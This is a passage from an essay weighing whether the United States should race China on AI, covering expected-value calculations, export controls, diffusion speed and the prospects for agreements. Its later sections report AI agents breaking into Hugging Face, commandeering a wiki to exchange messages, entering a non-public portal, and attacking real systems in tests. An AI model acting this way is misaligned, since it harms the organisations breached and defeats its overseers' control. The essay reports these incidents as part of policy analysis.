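When *v* is 0.6, the world without racing is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 on average, which the 5% risk reduces to 0.836. With racing, the average is 0.96, which the 10% risk reduces to 0.864, so racing is better. Racing is worse when *v* is 0.9, and the two policies are equal when *v* is about 0.74. Someone can therefore believe that a Chinese-led world would be worse and still oppose racing.

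Racing must also raise the chance of a liberal lead enough to justify the extra risk. When *v* is 0.6, the chance must rise from 70% to at least 82%.

People disagree about *v* partly because it averages different possibilities. Someone might see a one-in-five chance that a Chinese lead would bring permanent worldwide dictatorship, worth 0, and otherwise expect a world worth 0.9. Their *v* would be 0.72. Someone who thinks such a dictatorship would be worse than extinction could give that outcome a negative value. A Uyghur exile and a Kenyan farmer might also choose very different numbers, since they have different things to lose.

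The formula treats leading as all or nothing and gives both countries the same risk of catastrophe. It assumes that the liberal state stays liberal, though a government in a race might take and keep emergency powers over AI companies. It also leaves out the effect of an agreement to slow down, which could lower *r* without lowering *p*.

### How quickly does AI turn into power?

A lead of a few months is worth much less if armies and economies take years to make use of new AI. Jeffrey Ding argues in ChinAI that they do, whereas Anthropic's paper about 2028 says that a regime could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that they spread over decades. Electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through new weapons.

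Ding's modern example is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work, and they had to reorganise their own work around supervising it. An army would have to make similar changes on a far larger scale. China isn't especially quick to make such changes, since its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate.

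One of Ding's readers replied that Ding had hardly considered that AI might improve itself. This objection is stronger now than when Ding wrote in May, because AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei reported in September.

Faster research doesn't train officers or build drone factories, so Ding's objection still has force against the idea of a sudden Chinese drone army. It has much less force against the idea of a sudden gain in hacking, because a small team can use a new model as soon as it is ready. The Pentagon's experience with Maven fits neither account well. The Pentagon took years to build the system, but was using it with Claude in a war little more than a year after adding the model.

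Ding also objects that Anthropic offers only two scenarios, when there are many others. American companies could have the best models while Chinese factories make more use of AI, for example, or both governments could slow down after a serious accident. If such outcomes are likely, racing would achieve less than the two scenarios suggest.

### A lead in what?

Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots or better cyber defences. The gaps that matter are those that change what one side can do to the other. If China could attack American power stations and American systems could not detect the attack or repair the damage, that would be dangerous whichever country's models scored higher on benchmarks.

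He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's argument. Amodei worries that AI will escape human control, but when he writes about China, he treats AI as a tool the state can control. Both fears can be reasonable when nobody knows which will come true. But winning the race is worth less if the winner probably can't control its AI.

Some supporters of racing think a lost lead could never be recovered. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) writes that if the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could catch up by building more. But if each generation of AI builds the next, the country with the better AI will also improve faster. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, who says a country that has fallen behind may then never catch up.

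This could happen, but only if the rival can't copy the leader's work. Parrack warns that the American lead is largely illusory as long as China might steal a model's weights or distil the model, and that AI companies are not on course to keep out another state's spies. So far Chinese companies have stayed months behind without falling further back, although most of that record dates from before AI sped up research.

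Even a lasting lead in AI might not give one nuclear power a decisive strategic advantage over another. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads. A defence that stopped 95% of them would let at least 30 through, and no government could test it under real conditions beforehand. AI might eventually solve this problem, but a plan that depends on it needs stronger evidence than a general forecast that AI will be powerful.

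### How an American lead looks from Beijing

In a security dilemma, one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other arms too and both end up in more danger. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" favoring the Soviet Union. American intelligence found the next year that the United States was ahead, but the country still built about a thousand new missiles, and the Soviet Union spent much of the decade catching up.

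There are signs of the same pattern in AI. In his September 2026 essay, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked the start of a new stage in hacking that puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Anthropic fears the same for America if China builds such a model first. Chen also cited the use of AI in the war on Iran and complained that some countries were restricting technology in the name of national security.

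Beijing could therefore see a commanding American lead as a threat it has little time to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A resulting war could kill a great many people even if no AI escaped control. In the invented example, with *v* at 0.6, racing stops being worthwhile if it adds another three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

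The security dilemma explains less when a government wants more than safety. Beijing claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so American restraint would not remove that danger and might encourage an attack. The United States and its allies therefore have good reason to keep strong defences, including ones that use AI. But defences against hackers and drones threaten China much less than an attempt to gain lasting superiority would, and the United States can build them without trying to be two years ahead in everything.

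### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks supporters of racing to suppose that America gets AGI a year or two before China. China and other countries would rush to build their own once they saw it was possible. America could use its lead to sabotage Chinese projects, bomb datacentres, share the technology, or simply enjoy rapid growth while its rivals catch up. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options, and sees little point in winning if they choose the last one.

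America has been in a similar position before. It was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years communists took over Czechoslovakia with Soviet support and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. American leaders would not start a nuclear war to keep their monopoly, so it ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

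Amodei gave one answer to Gwern's question in his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He said that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own AI safe. That work would be useful even if China later caught up, because both countries might then have safer methods. This plan doesn't require anyone to bomb a datacentre, and it is a better reason to want a lead than the hope of defeating China.

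But a lead only makes caution possible, and American companies still compete with one another. Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and cites a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors sometimes reduces the danger. Anthropic decided in November to delay its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that a company at the frontier can use some of its lead. Six weeks is still much shorter than six months, though, and other companies don't have to follow.

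### Would the CCP be better at keeping control?

A government intent on holding power has reason to fear an AI it can't control. The political scientist Victor Shih made this point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, saying that Party leaders worry somebody, perhaps even inside the Party, could use AI to take power from them. He said they therefore care as much about being able to stop AI as about developing it. Shih expects them to put people in government agencies and companies with orders to stop a system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a team, because every large Chinese internet company does.

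So people who distrust the CCP's motives might still trust it to shut down a dangerous model. But Shih's example of a reason for shutting down a model was AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. Censors can recognise such material, but a model that hid its aims from its developers might produce nothing that looked suspicious, and finding the problem would take technical skill.

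Chen's list of six dangers fits Shih's account. The list begins with political security, followed by hacking, leaks of secrets, foreign control of technology, problems for social governance and changes in warfare. It does not include AI escaping human control. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Chen didn't mention human extinction and was most worried about social stability.

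Other parts of the Chinese leadership have gone further. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control and called for better measures against losing that control, according to Xinhua. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly, might produce AI with unintended goals and even threaten human survival, which is close to what Amodei and Kokotajlo fear.

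jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay may not signal a change of policy, and it does not call for slower development. jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not AI far beyond human ability. Some of their leaders talk openly about building systems that improve themselves, and Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

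The Party's control over information could also hide problems with an AI model. In December 2019 the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new disease that resembled SARS. Police made him sign a reprimand that accused him of spreading false statements. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who discovered that a model was deceiving its developers could tell an official privately. If the official did nothing, the engineer would take a serious risk by telling the public. Employees of American AI companies can go to newspapers, and some have resigned in protest, although this works only if somebody notices the danger in time.

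The effect on the case for racing depends on how much the risk of catastrophe differs between a Chinese lead and an American one. In the invented example, if a Chinese lead were ten percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe, the break-even value of *v* would rise from 0.74 to 0.83, so more people would have reason to race. If it were five points less likely to do so, the break-even value would fall to 0.71.

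### Safety practice in the two countries

American companies are ahead on published safety work. Few Chinese labs had released safety evaluations by 2025, and R1 complied with harmful requests, both of which are evidence of weaker precautions. Chinese experts acknowledge part of the problem. In *AI越界警示* (2026), an article in the state newspaper 新华每日电讯, Hu Naying of the state research institute CAICT wrote that China still needed better ways to evaluate models during development, test dangerous autonomous abilities and monitor systems after release.

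Hu's institute has started some of this work. After foreign companies reported that their models had broken out of test environments, the institute ran its own tests. It found that some frontier models attacked real systems without permission under certain conditions. Hu recommended independent tests before release, and isolated networks and human approval for risky actions. *People's Daily* reported in August that Chinese officials had also ordered a compulsory national standard on the safety of AI agents.

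Open weights are a harder problem. According to Zhou Li, a Chinese commentator, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws, and Z.ai published the model's full weights. Anthropic at first gave its most capable hacking model only to selected organisations. Even if DeepSeek has a team ready to shut down its models, that team can't switch off copies people have downloaded.

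But open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, safety rules stopped several American models from helping engineers analyse the attack. The engineers finished the investigation with an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

That attack is also a reason not to assume that American companies have the problem under control. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to exchange messages and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal, according to Parrack. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. These are the best-documented failures of control so far, and they happened in the United States, which is supposed to be more careful than China.

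They don't show that Chinese companies are safer. OpenAI had more capable systems, and it admitted what had happened, which allowed outsiders to investigate. A Chinese company might not have been free to do the same. American companies still publish more and have more experience testing for loss of control, so a Chinese lead today would probably be somewhat more dangerous. There is too little evidence to quantify the difference, and it could shrink quickly if China's new tests and standards work.

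### What are export controls for?

Helen Toner of CSET told Rob Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on the goal of American export controls. She said people in Washington could agree that China was bad, so a policy that hurt China could win support without anyone explaining how to tell whether it was working. The goal matters because chip limits that slow China's training of frontier models may do little to stop its police from using older models.

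The best argument for the controls, which Amodei made to ChinaTalk, is that they can widen America's lead without making American companies work faster. If the controls in the invented example raised the chance of a liberal lead to 90% and left the risk of catastrophe at 5%, they would be worthwhile even for someone who set *v* at 0.9. They would no longer be worthwhile for that person if their side effects raised the risk to about 7%.

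Those side effects could include a more hostile China and less cooperation on safety. The *Qiushi* essay blames export controls for damaging trust and making it harder to work together on military AI and risk assessments. Ding worries that the controls will push China to build its own advanced chips and arrange supply chains that future controls can't reach.

Whether the controls are worth that drawback depends largely on timing. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. If he is right, a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2037 matters little. If Ding is right and AI takes a decade or more to change national power, the controls may give China a reason to become self-sufficient in chips just before they matter most.

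The recent speed-up in AI research makes Amodei's timing more plausible, so controls on the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools seem easier to justify than racing. This doesn't justify every restriction that would hurt a Chinese company.

### How much can democracies slow down?

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead is meant to stop China from overtaking them. But it allows the least caution when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

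The argument for racing may also underestimate how much time America has. Parrack argues that America's more important advantage is in computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. It could therefore put some of that power into safety and still keep up. Even if the models became equal, America could run about nine times as many copies to defend its networks and do other work.

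Parrack's figures have weaknesses. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs apart, and the controls that protect the advantage could fail. But slowing down may set American companies back less than it appears to. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these.

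A Chinese company can get closer by learning from American models while American companies pause. But copying can't put it ahead, because once it caught up, it would have no better model to copy. America might therefore lose its lead without falling behind, which would be much less dangerous than the outcome Amodei's rule is meant to prevent.

Many safety measures don't require a slowdown on this scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such measures would weaken America's position too little to matter, and might even strengthen it. Better security against theft, for example, makes AI safer and also protects America's lead.

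A longer slowdown would probably require China to slow down too. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says Washington needs to work seriously to ensure Chinese restraint if it wants to pace its own companies. Such restraint was far off in September, as Rao (2026) describes in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

### Agreements between rivals

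The United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit dangerous weapons without sharing values, and being able to check compliance mattered more than that difference. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of certain ranges, and inspectors from each side watched the other do it. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

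AI is harder to inspect than missiles. From outside, a datacentre training a dangerous model may look much like one answering customers' questions. Devices in the chips could eventually help inspectors tell the difference. Ding notes that export controls would make such a system harder to set up, presumably because China would be reluctant to accept American devices and might by then be using its own chips.

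The *Qiushi* essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Working on these might build some trust but would not make frontier AI safer. In November, after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed to some "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes that China's account of the meeting was short and added little detail.

A more useful first step would be for the two governments to exchange reports of AI systems escaping control and agree on tests for this behaviour. Neither would have to change its views on free speech, reveal how its best models work or trust the other to slow down. Companies can also help by publishing their safety methods. Amodei said in 2025 that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's. Copying them would reduce the danger even if DeepSeek's motives were purely commercial.

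In the same interview, Amodei said that American officials had found little Chinese interest in discussing AI safety, and that serious cooperation would need compelling evidence of a danger to every country. The Hugging Face attack and CAICT's tests provide some of that evidence. They have made officials and companies in both countries more worried, but neither government has agreed to slow down.
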